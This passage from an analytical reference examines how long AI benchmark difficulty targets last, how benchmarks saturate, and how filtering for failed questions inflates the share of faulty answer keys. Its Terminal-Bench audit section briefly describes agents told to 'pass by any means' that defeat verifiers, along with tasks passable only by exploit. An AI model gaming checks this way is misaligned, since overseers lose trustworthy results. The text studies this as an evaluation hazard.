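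A cap on scores can fail much sooner. Suppose a builder promises that the best models will score below 30%, and the best one scores 25% at release. The top score has to rise by only 0.25 logits to break the cap, which takes about six weeks. If the top score starts at 10%, the cap lasts about eight months.

Builders can also choose a starting score based on how long they want the best score to stay under a cap. To stay under 30% for a year, the best score has to start at about 5%, while a 70% cap allows a start of about 24%. The lower cap makes it harder to measure the best models during that year, because their scores start so close to zero.

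### Choosing a start for a planned life

A builder who knows roughly how long a benchmark needs to last can choose the starting score that gives the most information over that period. The information from a question is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the model's pass rate, and peaks at 50%. The best model will not stay at 50%, so the aim is to maximize the average of *p*(1 − *p*) over the benchmark's planned life.

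The S-shaped curve makes this easy to calculate. At any point, the rate at which the score rises per logit is itself *p*(1 − *p*). The average over a period is therefore the total rise in the score divided by the number of logits covered:

average of *p*(1 − *p*) = (*p*₁ − *p*₀) / [logit(*p*₁) − logit(*p*₀)]

If scores rise at a steady pace in logits, the number of logits gained depends only on the length of the period. The best plan then maximizes the rise in percentage points, which happens when the model reaches 50% halfway through. At 2 logits a year, a benchmark meant to last one year should start near 27% and end near 73%. One meant to last two years should start near 12% and end near 88%, and one meant to last three should start near 5%.

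The next table, also this reference's own calculation, shows what a builder loses by starting elsewhere. The highest possible value is 0.25.

| Starting score | Average over one year | Over two years | Over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| 12% | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| 27% | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| 50% | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| 70% | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.05 |

Most plausible starting scores are fairly informative. For a two-year benchmark, starting at 27% gives about 90% as much information as starting at the ideal 12%. Extreme starting scores lose much more information. For example, a benchmark that starts at 2% gives about a quarter as much information in its first year as one that starts at 27%, so it would need roughly four times as many questions to measure the best model equally well.

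The two kinds of lifetime can also conflict. A benchmark with a starting score of 24% keeps the best score below 70% for a year and is close to ideal for measurement over that year. One with a starting score of 5% keeps the best score below 30% over the same period but gives only about half as much information.

All of this concerns only the best model. On a benchmark with the same slope as Humanity's Last Exam, a model seven ECI points behind the leader is about one logit lower, so it scores about 12% when the leader scores 27%. A builder who wants to compare a wider group of models should therefore start with a somewhat higher score. A builder who plans to replace the questions every six months should also start higher, since the ideal starting score for a six-month life is about 38%.

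### When the estimate fails

The biggest weakness of this estimate is that the pace of 2 logits a year comes from one exam. On another benchmark, the same improvement in models can raise scores much faster or more slowly, depending on the benchmark's slope, which is the number of logits gained per ECI point. Epoch AI gives two examples with the same overall difficulty. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, the original version of the coloured-grid puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML but only 13 on ARC-AGI.

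At 14 points a year, the best models would gain about 1.1 logits a year on a benchmark with WeirdML's slope and 2.9 on one with ARC-AGI's. Scores would take 33 months to rise from 30% to 90% on the first, and 25 months to rise from 2% to 90% on the second. A builder can therefore gain more time by varying the difficulty of the tasks than by lowering the starting score to near zero. The risk of rapid saturation is greatest when a builder keeps only tasks of nearly equal difficulty, because once models can do some of them, they can soon do almost all of them.

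Builders can roughly estimate the slope before publication by running several models whose ECI scores they know. Six of the models in the launch results for Terminal-Bench 3.0 have ECI scores between about 156 and 162. A straight line fitted to their logits has a slope of about 0.18 logits per ECI point, or 2.6 logits a year. At that pace, starting at 10% instead of 34.4% would have given the maintainers about seven more months. This estimate is rough because the six models have similar ECI scores, and each score is uncertain by two or three points either way.

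#### Uncertain starting points

Very low starting scores also make the calculation unreliable. If a model answers two of 100 questions correctly, its true pass rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 7%, and the ends of that range are about 21 months apart. If it answers 30 correctly, the range is 21% to 40%, and the ends are about five months apart. The formula gives no estimate for a benchmark on which every model scores zero.

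Ho and colleagues had a related problem placing the newest benchmarks on their scale. Few models had done well on them, so nearly all the scores came from the flat part of the curve. They think their method probably overestimated these benchmarks' difficulty. A builder who relied on those estimates would expect a new benchmark to last longer than it will.

Guessing creates a different kind of flat stretch in the scores. A model that scores 30% on four-option questions may know the answers to only about 7% of them, so the benchmark starts much closer to the bottom than the score suggests.

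#### Faulty questions

The formula assumes that a strong enough model can approach 100%, but wrong answer keys prevent this. If 5% of the keys are wrong, a benchmark that starts at 30% takes about 22 months to reach 90% instead of 18. The extra four months don't make the benchmark more useful, because the best models are already close to the highest possible score by then. If more than 10% of the keys are wrong, even a model that answers every question correctly will score below 90%.

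A benchmark can contain many errors. *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* describes corrections to Epoch AI's set of very difficult math problems with known answers. Some of these errors may not have affected the final answer. But a benchmark builder who estimated the pace of progress by comparing scores from before and after the audit would have mistaken the effect of the corrections for improvement in the models.

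#### Changes in pace

The calculation also assumes that models will keep improving at the same rate. A builder planning in mid-2024 would have seen models gain about 6 ECI points a year. At that rate, scores on a benchmark with the slope of Humanity's Last Exam would take 43 months to rise from 30% to 90%. After reasoning models appeared, growth reached 14 points a year, which shortens the same rise to 18 months. Ho and colleagues tested for such a change in their own data and found that progress had been nearly twice as fast since the spring of 2024.

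One developer can be responsible for much of an acceleration. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) attributes the change in 2024 to OpenAI's models and reports that Anthropic's showed a similar doubling of pace only in late 2025. It suggests that the second acceleration may have come from Anthropic later making the same advance in training reasoning models. If so, the best scores can start rising faster because one company adopts a method that another already uses.

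Scores rise in steps as companies release new models, even when the average pace is constant. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 169 on the ECI in September 2026, and Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 two months later. A five-point step would take the best score from 50% to about 67% on a benchmark with the slope of Humanity's Last Exam. Fable 5.2 was also about six points above Epoch AI's trend line, or five months ahead of it. Bogaart and colleagues caution that this is a single data point, but one such release would be enough to break a cap that a builder expected to last five months.

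The yearly rate may also be less certain than the ranking of models suggests. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built a similar capability scale to adjust the price of AI services for quality, then left out benchmarks that showed signs of models having seen the questions in training. This hardly changed the ranking of models (the correlation was 0.998), but it changed the distances between models enough to move the estimated yearly price change by 0.49 log points, compared with a main estimate of a 0.73-point fall. The lifetime formula depends on the same kind of distances, so a builder should treat its results as accurate to within a factor of perhaps two and check them against how long earlier targets lasted.

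## How long published difficulty targets have held

Huang and colleagues made the most direct measurement of how long a target holds, using the questions about everyday life in Taiwan that they published in October 2026 as part of OpenTWBench. They recorded which reference models they used, when they fixed the list and what range of scores resulted, then checked that range against newer results. Benchmark builders usually report how models score at release and leave others to notice when the figures go out of date.

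### A band that expired within seven weeks

The team froze its pool of seven reference models on 24 August 2026. On the 1,696 questions that at least one of them got wrong, the seven scored between 46.9% and 74.6%, with a median of about 54%.

By 14 October the public leaderboard listed 108 models, with 57 below the band, 29 inside it and 22 above it. Eight models scored above 85%, and the best reached 91.6%. The team concludes that the band had come to cover the middle of the field instead of the top. More exactly, it covered about the 53rd to the 80th percentile.

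A change in scoring does not explain the result. Until 14 October, the leaderboard accepted answers in the wrong format if a program could still find an option letter in the text. When the team began to enforce the format, the median published score fell by 2.4 points, so the stricter rule made it harder for models to exceed the band.

The choice of reference models matters more. All seven, including Llama-3.3-70B and gpt-oss-120b, were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Google's Gemini models, which are not open-weight, took the first three places on the leaderboard. The band therefore only ever described the best of the seven models the team had chosen, rather than the best models of August 2026.

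As a rough guide, scores on Humanity's Last Exam have risen by about 2 logits a year. At that pace, a score of 74.6% would rise to about 80% in 51 days and would take about eight months to reach 91.6%, a gain of 1.3 logits. Scores on the Taiwan questions may rise faster, but they would have to rise nearly five times as fast to close the whole gap in 51 days, so most of the gap probably existed when the team froze the pool. If the team had included a Gemini model, they might have found that their range was already too low.

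### Calibration and discrimination

Huang and colleagues drew on this experience to distinguish a benchmark's calibration lifetime, during which its stated band remains true, from its discriminative lifetime, during which it still separates models. They put the first at about six weeks and describe the second as long. They warn that a paper that confuses the two "will be wrong within a release cycle".

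Six weeks is best read as a maximum. The team checked the band 51 days after the freeze and found that it did not hold. For frontier models, it may have failed much sooner or never held at all.

The long discriminative lifetime is only expected, since the benchmark was less than two months old. The team's evidence is that scores still spanned 91 points, or 66 among models that reliably used the required answer format. But this spread includes very weak models, while the top eight all scored between 85% and 91.6%. With 1,696 questions, two of these models must differ by more than about 2 points for the gap to be distinguishable from random error, so the benchmark could still separate some of them but not all. Its useful life for comparing only the best models may therefore be much shorter than the full spread suggests.

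The team's remedy is to publish how many reference models answered each question correctly, so that others can select a harder subset without writing new questions. The size of that subset depends on how many questions the best models still get wrong. The top model missed about 142, so even a subset that included all of them could contain only about 560 questions if that model were to score 74.6%, the old upper limit. Restoring that limit would therefore mean dropping two thirds of the benchmark, and a larger share of the remaining questions might be faulty.

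### Four benchmarks with longer histories

The next table shows what happened to four older benchmarks. Only two had a published target for task scores. Of the other two, Humanity's Last Exam had a rule for individual questions, and FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very difficult mathematics problems with known answers, had a low reported score at release.

| Benchmark | Released | What the builders stated | Best early score | Later score | When models passed the stated level |
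|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | June 2024 | Top models between 30% and 70% on each task, loosely | 64.7% (o1-preview) | About 79%, on updated questions | Within three months on at least one task |
| FrontierMath, Tiers 1–3 | November 2024 | No maximum; a result of under 2% | Under 2% | 87% on the corrected version (Claude Fable 5, June 2026) | No target; 40.3% after 13 months |
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | Reference models fail each question | 8.0% without tools (o1) | 59.0% without tools (Claude Fable 5, June 2026) | No overall target; above 50% within 17 months |
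| BIG-Bench Extra Hard | February 2025 | Two reference models below 70% on each task | 54.2% of all questions (o3-mini) | No score in OpenAI's September 2026 launch results | At release, by a model outside the rule |

#### BIG-Bench Extra Hard and LiveBench

The 70% cap on BIG-Bench Extra Hard applied only to its two reference models. Another frontier model, o3-mini, already exceeded 70% on five tasks when the benchmark was released.

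If scores rose by 2 logits a year, the best models would have passed 70% on all the questions combined about four months after the benchmark's release, in the summer of 2025. This estimate is hard to check against recent results. OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra lists about 40 evaluations but neither BIG-Bench Extra Hard nor LiveBench. When developers stop reporting a benchmark, its target can fail without anyone recording the date.

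In September 2024, three months after the benchmark's release, o1-preview scored above the target band on at least one LiveBench task. Top overall scores took longer to pass 70%. Akhtar and colleagues put them at around 79%, using data that appear to date from late 2025.

Replacing questions probably slowed the rise in scores. The best models took a little over a year to go from 64.7% to 79%, a gain of about 0.7 logits at roughly a third of the pace on Humanity's Last Exam. But the updates did not keep the best models' scores within the range the builders had wanted.

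LiveBench also stopped separating the leading models. The top five scored within 1.09 points of each other, but on 1,000 questions at that level, a gap must exceed about 3.6 points to be distinguishable from random error. The five models may have been about equally good, in which case no reasonable number of questions would have ranked them. Either way, customers could no longer use the benchmark to choose among them, although a fifth of the scale remained unused.

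#### Humanity's Last Exam

The exam's failure filter set no maximum for later models' scores, so the exam had no overall target that could expire. The closest thing to a target was its builders' forecast that models could plausibly exceed 50% by the end of 2025. Claude Fable 5 was above 50% without tools in June 2026, so for models working without tools, the forecast was early by at most about six months.

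The exam still separated strong models almost two years after its release. With tools, OpenAI lists scores of 65.0% for Claude Fable 5.1, 63.8% for Fable 5, 63.6% for Claude Opus 5 and 57.2% for GPT-6 Astra. The three Claude models are too close to rank, but their lead over Astra is far larger than random error. Fable 5.2 later scored 74.2%, and its lead over all four is also far larger than random error.

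A clear gap between models on one exam does not show which is more capable overall. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that Astra had the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index in the same month, two points ahead of Fable 5.1. The exam can still separate models well while measuring something narrower than general ability.

#### FrontierMath and the forecasts of 2024

Glazer and colleagues (2024) introduced FrontierMath and reported that the leading models solved under 2% of its problems. Epoch AI also asked prominent mathematicians about the problems. Terence Tao expected them to resist AI for at least several years, and Timothy Gowers thought that getting even one right was well beyond the systems of the time.

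Thirteen months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Thinking solved a record 40.3% of Tiers 1–3, the main part of the collection, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Bogaart and colleagues reported that Claude Fable 5 reached 87% in June 2026, 19 months after the release, although corrections to the problems had raised scores generally.

"Resist" has no exact threshold, but a benchmark no longer resists AI in any ordinary sense once a model solves 40% of its problems, so Tao's forecast failed in little more than a year. Mathematicians could judge how difficult the problems were for people, but the forecast came at an unlucky time. OpenAI had previewed its first reasoning model only two months earlier, and the best models were about to start improving more than twice as fast.

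Much later forecasts by people who followed the models closely also went out of date quickly. In October 2025, Greg Burnham of Epoch AI found that models had between them solved 57% of FrontierMath problems at least once. Epoch AI summarises his conclusion as "Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models". That may have been right for the models of that month, but eight months later a single new model scored 87% on the corrected version of the benchmark.

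FrontierMath is a harder test of the lifetime formula than Humanity's Last Exam because its starting score was lower. Its score rose from 2% to 40.3%, a gain of 3.5 logits, in 13 months. At the pace of Humanity's Last Exam, that gain would have taken 21 months. Both FrontierMath scores predate the corrections. A builder who expected a 2% starting score to leave about three years before models reached 90% would have had little more than half that time at FrontierMath's pace.

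FrontierMath's hardest problems did not stay difficult for much longer. They are in Tier 4, a set that Epoch AI added and that now has 43 problems. Fable 5 scored 88% on it in June 2026, about the same as on the supposedly easier tiers, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* explains that two Tier 4 problems are public and that scores normally come from the private ones, so Astra's score corresponds to 40 out of 41.

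OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, which is some reason for caution about its own models' results. But Fable 5 is an Anthropic model, so OpenAI's access cannot explain the 87%.

By May 2026 Burnham had written an obituary for what he called classic reasoning benchmarks. According to the summary, builders of new ones will have to give up at least one of four things: a text-only format, short tasks, easy grading, and tasks on which human experts still do better. FrontierMath had tried to keep all four. On this view, making the same sort of test harder, so that models score lower at launch, no longer makes it last much longer.

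### Saturation across 60 benchmarks

Individual histories cannot show whether these benchmarks were typical. Akhtar and colleagues collected the top scores on 60 text-based benchmarks and looked for features that distinguished the saturated ones. They presented the study at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference.

Under the paper's definition, a benchmark is saturated only if the best models are statistically tied and score close to the highest level the benchmark seems to allow. If they are tied well below that level, the benchmark counts as stagnated. Matching human performance does not count as saturation, because models can pass that point and still differ from one another.

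#### How the index works

The index compares the distance between the first and fifth models with the random error that might be expected in their scores. If *s*₁ and *s*₅ are those scores, written as fractions, and *n* is the number of questions, the calculation is:

*E* = √[(*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)) / √*n*]

*R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / *E*

index = e^(−*R*²)

*E* is the estimated error in the difference between the first and fifth models' scores, and *R* is that difference divided by *E*. If the two scores are the same, *R* is 0 and the index is 1. As the difference grows, the index falls quickly towards 0. Akhtar and colleagues call an index of 0.7 or more high saturation and 0.9 or more very high.

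On MATH-500, for example, the top five scores run from 98.2% to 99.2%. The estimated error is 3.4 points, so *R* is about 0.3 and the index is 0.92. The paper works through four other cases, including LiveCodeBench (programming problems) and TruthfulQA (which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions).

| Benchmark | Questions | Gap between first and fifth | Index | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
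| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 | Very high |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 points | 0.92 | Very high |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 points | 0.77 | High |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 points | 0.55 | Moderate |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 points | 0.22 | Low |

Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation, 14 of them very high. The index has no term for the distance to the maximum score, so it shows only whether the leading models are tied. LiveBench has the highest value in the table even though its leading models scored around 79%, which the paper describes as stagnation. Models may therefore still have plenty of room to improve on some of the 29.

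The count also depends on how the index estimates random error. The usual estimate divides by the number of questions, but the index divides by the square root of that number, so it treats a test of 2,500 questions as if it had 50. Akhtar and colleagues did this to keep a few huge benchmarks from appearing unsaturated merely because of their size. With the usual estimate, the index for MATH-500 falls from 0.92 to 0.14, which would move it from very high saturation to low.

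Using the usual estimate for all 60 benchmarks left only about 18% in the same category. The order of the benchmarks changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.92. The study is therefore better evidence of how benchmarks rank by saturation than of how many are saturated.

#### Which features mattered

In a regression that included the features together, a benchmark's age and its number of questions had the most consistent relationships with saturation. Larger tests were less saturated. This is partly a result of the index's formula, because more questions reduce the estimated error and so lower the index for the same scores. More questions do help to separate models, but the regression cannot show how much of the relationship goes beyond this arithmetic.

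The paper found only a weak link between a benchmark's age and saturation. Of the benchmarks released in the previous two years, 42.9% were already saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. The average index was 0.51 for the youngest group, 0.52 for the middle group and 0.60 for the oldest, and the trend was not statistically significant.

Several common precautions showed no clear benefit:

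- Private benchmarks were about as saturated as public ones, although the study had only four private benchmarks to compare with 56 public ones.
- Asking for written answers made no meaningful difference compared with offering a fixed set of options.
- Benchmarks that fill in a standard template did not differ significantly from those with more varied questions.
- Multilingual benchmarks were less saturated than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average, which explains most of the difference.

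More popular benchmarks, as measured by citations, were more saturated, but the relationship was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for the benchmarks' age.

Benchmarks whose questions were written or chosen by experts were less saturated than crowdsourced ones of similar age, and Akhtar and colleagues name ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard as examples that had lasted. ARC-AGI has since become saturated, so expert design may have delayed saturation but did not prevent it. OpenAI's September 2026 table shows five models scoring between 97.5% and 98.5% on the original ARC-AGI, close enough for a saturation index above 0.9.

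#### Whether a low starting score helped

The study did not test whether benchmarks with lower pass rates at release took longer to saturate. Its regression included age, size, popularity, language, format, construction method and known faults, but not the starting score, so its results are not evidence for or against setting difficulty by pass rate.

The researchers recorded the best score in each benchmark's original paper, so someone could use their data to test whether benchmarks with lower starting scores last longer. Release dates complicate the comparison. MATH started at 6.9% in 2021 and GPQA Diamond at 38.8% in 2023, and the best models were close to the top of both by late 2025. MATH started lower and lasted longer, but its first three years fell in a period of slower progress. A fair test would compare benchmarks released at about the same time, and builders have published few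 such pairs that differ mainly in their starting scores.

### When a low score serves as evidence of safety

For most users, an expired target is an inconvenience, because they can compare models on a harder test instead. It matters more when a developer uses a test to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, since this argument works only while models fail the test. A model that fails the test's tasks probably cannot do harder ones in the real world, but a model that passes them all may be just above the test's level or far beyond it.

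ExploitBench measures whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in late June 2026, scored 78.5%. GPT-6 Astra, released ten weeks later, scored 100%. OpenAI ran both without the safeguards it uses in its products, to find out what the models could do.

A perfect score could not rule anything out, and OpenAI suspected that it might also overstate Astra's ability, because the vulnerabilities were old enough to have been in the model's training data. OpenAI therefore built another version of the test with vulnerabilities from the previous three months and also used SRE-Bench, in which models must work out what a program does without seeing its source code.

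| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 78.5% | 100.0% |
| ExploitBench, June–August 2026 | 5.5% | 39.0% |
| ExploitGym | 30.3% | 42.4% |
| SRE-Bench, one attempt | 55.9% | 88.0% |
| SRE-Bench, up to four attempts | 68.7% | 99.2% |

Sol could already do most of what the original ExploitBench measured, but it rarely succeeded with more recent vulnerabilities. Astra's success rate on these was seven times as high. SRE-Bench left little room to measure improvement from the day OpenAI reported it, because Astra solved nearly everything with four attempts.

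In assessments led by experts, Astra also used previously unknown vulnerabilities to run its own code in browsers hardened against attack. OpenAI concluded that the model met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to judge whether a model could cause severe harm. It released Astra with stronger safeguards, including refusals to write working attacks.

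In this case the developer could decide without relying on a saturated test because experts had watched the model carry out the dangerous task. The decision is harder when a model falls just short of a threshold, because experts may fail to draw out an ability the model has, and a benchmark with no difficult tasks left cannot show whether the model has it. Evaluators outside cybersecurity face the same problem. Kinniment and colleagues at METR warned in the title of their November 2026 update that abilities relevant to AI research are "getting harder to measure".

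Replacing the test helps for only a limited time. Vulnerabilities from the summer of 2026 will be old by the time developers train later models, so a test that depends on fresh ones needs new material every few months. A low starting score doesn't guarantee that a test will stay difficult for long, either. Suppose a developer had treated a score below 30% on the recent vulnerabilities as a sign that a model was safe to release. At the pace of progress on Humanity's Last Exam, the best model should have taken about a year to rise from 5.5% to 30%, but Astra passed 30% ten weeks after Sol's release.

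## Whether questions that every model fails are hard or faulty

If a question's answer key is wrong, a model that works out the right answer is marked wrong. A filter that keeps only the questions every model fails therefore keeps faulty questions along with hard ones. It also makes faulty questions a larger share of the benchmark, because it removes the sound questions that models can answer but hardly any of the faulty ones.

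Suppose that 5% of draft questions have wrong keys and that the reference models always fail those, while they fail only 10% of the sound questions. Out of 1,000 drafts, all 50 faulty questions survive the filter, but only 95 of the 950 sound ones do. The finished benchmark has 145 questions, and 34% of them are faulty. In general, if *e* is the share of drafts that are faulty and *f* is the share of sound questions that the models fail:

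faulty share after filtering = *e* / (*e* + (1 − *e*)*f*)

The better the reference models are, the worse the result. The table keeps the draft error rate at 5%.

| Sound questions that the models fail | Questions kept from 1,000 drafts | Faulty share of those kept |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 810 | 6% |
| 50% | 525 | 10% |
| 10% | 145 | 34% |
| 2% | 69 | 72% |

Reviewing the questions after filtering can still leave a high error rate. If reviewers catch half of the 50 faulty questions in the 10% case, 21% of the remaining questions are still faulty. They would have to catch 45 to get back to the original error rate of 5%.

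Real models do not always fail faulty questions. They sometimes guess the option that the answer key wrongly marks as correct, or make the same mistake as the question's writer. A vague instruction may mislead a model on one attempt but not the next. The true share of faulty questions would then be somewhat lower than the formula gives.

### The audit of Terminal-Bench 3

Terminal-Bench's maintainers kept detailed records while building version 3.0, including of the tasks they rejected. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues, 2026) uses a snapshot of these records to study 639 tasks that agents had attempted. Most of them never reached the published benchmark, which had 74 tasks.

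The records cover 28,801 trials, which cost about $106,000 to run. In 21,219, an agent simply attempted the task. In another 4,668, testers told the agent to pass by any means, which shows whether it can cheat the verifier. The other trials were controls. In 1,605, the verifier graded the task author's reference solution, which should pass, and in 1,309 it graded an empty submission, which should fail.

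The team counted a pass as honest only if it came from an ordinary attempt. No agent had an honest pass on 125 tasks, about a fifth of the total. A leaderboard would show each of these all-fail tasks as 0%. To find out why they had no honest passes, the team applied a series of checks in a fixed order and labelled each task with the first description that fitted.

| Description, in the order checked | Label | Tasks |
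|---|---|---|
| The reference solution fails | Broken reference solution | 14 |
| Infrastructure faults cause at least half of the ordinary failures | Infrastructure-limited | 8 |
| There is firm evidence that a submission can pass by defeating the verifier | Passable only by exploit | 4 |
| The records include at least one run of the reference solution, and every run passes | Certified-unsolved candidate | 78 |
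| None of the above | Uncertain | 21 |

At least 26 of the 125 tasks (21%) therefore had a fault that explained the zero pass rate or cast doubt on it. If all the uncertain tasks are faulty too, the figure rises to 38%. A benchmark made up of every all-fail task in these records would have been about as unreliable as the one in the worked example.

A pass rate of zero can have very different causes, as two of the tasks show. Agents failed all 33 attempts at a task called iron-codex, and a typical attempt produced about 275,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. The reference solution passed, so the task was probably solvable. On pipeline-tied-weights, all 18 ordinary attempts ended in an infrastructure failure before the agent had done any substantial work.

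#### What the certified label means

Lue Chee Lip and colleagues caution that the "certified" label on 78 tasks means only that the task author's solution passed, infrastructure faults did not dominate, nobody found firm evidence of an exploit and every agent failed. The verifier might still reject other correct solutions. Agents might also have failed at something incidental, such as installing software, before reaching the part meant to be difficult.

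The evidence is also weak for 53 of the 78 tasks, because the records contain only one run of the reference solution for each. If the team had required two successful runs, only 25 tasks would have qualified. The other 53 aren't necessarily faulty, but a task whose verifier gives inconsistent results could pass once by luck.

Other choices mattered less. Changing the threshold for blaming infrastructure changed the labels of only one to three tasks. An automatic panel of judges agreed with the team's labels on 41 of 53 disputed trials. Ivan Bercovich, who co-wrote the paper, also reviews tasks for Terminal-Bench, so the audit is not fully independent of the benchmark, though its findings are not favorable to it.

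#### Pass rates of rejected tasks

The maintainers had closed 555 proposals without accepting them. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues used a language model to read the review discussions and pick the main reason for each rejection, then compared the average honest pass rates.

| Main reason for rejection | Average pass rate |
|---|---|
| Not difficult enough | 64% |
| Poor quality or incorrect metadata | 45% |
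| Verifier that agents could cheat | 41% |
| Broken setup or unpredictable results | 18% |
| Ambiguous or incomplete instructions | 17% |
| Verifier too closely tied to one solution, or task too hard | 10% |

A pass-rate cap of 30% on each task would have excluded most of the easy tasks but let through many that were ambiguous or broken. A target band of 30% to 70% would not have reliably excluded tasks with verifiers that agents could cheat, because pass rates on those tasks averaged 41%.

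The maintainers rejected many tasks that agents struggled with. Insufficient difficulty was the most common reason for rejection, but agents succeeded at most 20% of the time on about 42% of the 349 rejected tasks they had attempted. The breakdown by reason is approximate because the language model read each discussion once and gave only one reason, even if a task had several faults.

### FrontierMath version 2

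A benchmark can contain many faulty questions even if nobody chose them because models failed them. Epoch AI says expert mathematicians wrote and vetted FrontierMath's problems, and doesn't mention removing the ones models could solve. The problems were very hard to check, since a typical one takes a researcher in the right field several hours to solve.

Epoch AI greatly underestimated the number of errors in FrontierMath. It estimated an error rate of 7% when the benchmark first came out, according to its *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025). By October 2025 it knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and assumed an error rate of 10% to be cautious. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI said in a notice that month, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, that it believed most of the flags were valid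 and that a thorough human review would follow.

Version 2 came out on 12 June 2026. Epoch AI's final figure was higher still, with errors found in 42% of the original 350 problems.

| Part | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Left in version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 |

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives examples of errors corrected in an earlier round of repairs, in January 2026. The grading program for one problem was faulty, and five versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 turned out to have answered correctly. Another problem was misstated, and two models solved it once Epoch AI had fixed the wording. A public sample problem also had a mistake in its statement, and several models had correctly answered the problem as printed rather than the one its author intended.

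#### The effect on scores and rankings

Bogaart and colleagues describe the errors as "small but critical" and report that version 2 raised scores across the board but left the ranking of models much the same. GPT-5.4 Pro, for example, scored 50% on Tiers 1–3 and 38% on Tier 4 of the original, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. On version 2 it scored 82.5% and 58.5%, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026). Differences between the runs might account for some of this gain, but errors in the answer keys and problem statements could explain nearly all of it on Tiers 1–3.

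The original score covers the 290 private problems in those tiers. If errors made 42% of them impossible to get right, about 168 were sound. GPT-5.4 Pro's original score was equivalent to solving 145 problems, or 86% of the sound ones, which is close to its 82.5% on version 2. By this estimate, most of the problems that seemed too difficult for the model in early 2026 were faulty.

The ranking hardly changed because a problem that no model can get right lowers every model's score. These errors matter more to a benchmark builder with a difficulty target, because the target depends on the scores rather than the ranking. If Epoch AI had promised that models would score below 60% on Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro would have stayed under that cap on the original version and exceeded it by more than 20 points on the corrected one.

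The errors also change how to read Burnham's estimate that less than 70% of FrontierMath was within reach in October 2025. Burnham pooled 127 runs of various models and found that 125 of the 290 private problems had never been solved. After allowing for an error rate of 10%, he judged that about 20% of the benchmark was probably out of reach. But if errors affected 42% of the private problems, the same share as in the whole collection, about 122 were faulty. The faulty problems and the unsolved ones probably overlapped a great deal, though not necessarily completely, since a model can occasionally match a wrong answer key.

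Burnham had also tested whether more attempts would help. He picked ten of the unsolved problems at random and ran GPT-5 100 more times on each, beyond the original 32 attempts. It solved none of them. One would expect this result if the problems were far too hard for GPT-5, but also if their answer keys were wrong.

Selecting the hardest problems by keeping only those that a model failed would have greatly increased the share of faulty ones. Claude Fable 5 failed about 13% of the corrected problems in Tiers 1–3. Assuming that it also failed every problem with an error, about 85% of the problems it failed in the original collection would have been faulty.

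### Errors in Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam kept questions that models failed, but few people could check those questions. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that expert reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question.

FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, noticed mistakes in Humanity's Last Exam when it tested its agents on the chemistry and biology questions. In July 2025 it published an audit of the 321 questions in those subjects that had no images. One of its agents compared the official answers with published research, and independent specialists helped with the checking. FutureHouse found that peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted about 29% of the answers. Ríos (2025) adds in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* that the literature supported about half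 and that the remaining 20% or so depended on interpretation.

Ríos traces the errors to the way the organisers selected questions, which is arithmetically plausible. If 5.4% of the 70,000 or so submission attempts had wrong keys and models always failed those, they would make up 29% of the 13,000 that got through. Experts writing very difficult questions could easily get 5.4% of the keys wrong. The match is rough, because reviewers later removed some faulty questions and because chemistry and biology may have differed from other subjects.

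The organisers responded in September 2025 by revising their paper. They had checked a health-focused subset themselves and put the error rate at 18%. They said it would have been 25%, close to FutureHouse's figure, if they had counted every question where a single expert disagreed with the answer key.

Much of the dispute is therefore about how many experts have to object before a question counts as wrong. A single expert may object because they don't know an obscure result the answer depends on, so counting every objection exaggerates the number of errors. Requiring several experts to agree misses errors that only one of them is qualified to spot. FutureHouse's standard has a different weakness, which is that the published papers it relies on can be wrong or out of date.

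Neither check covered the whole exam, and the 321 questions are only about an eighth of it. Model scores give a rough upper limit on the share of all questions that are faulty. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools, so if models always fail faulty questions, at most about 26% of the exam is faulty. Even if only 18% were faulty, those questions would, on the same assumption, make up about 70% of the ones Fable 5.2 got wrong.

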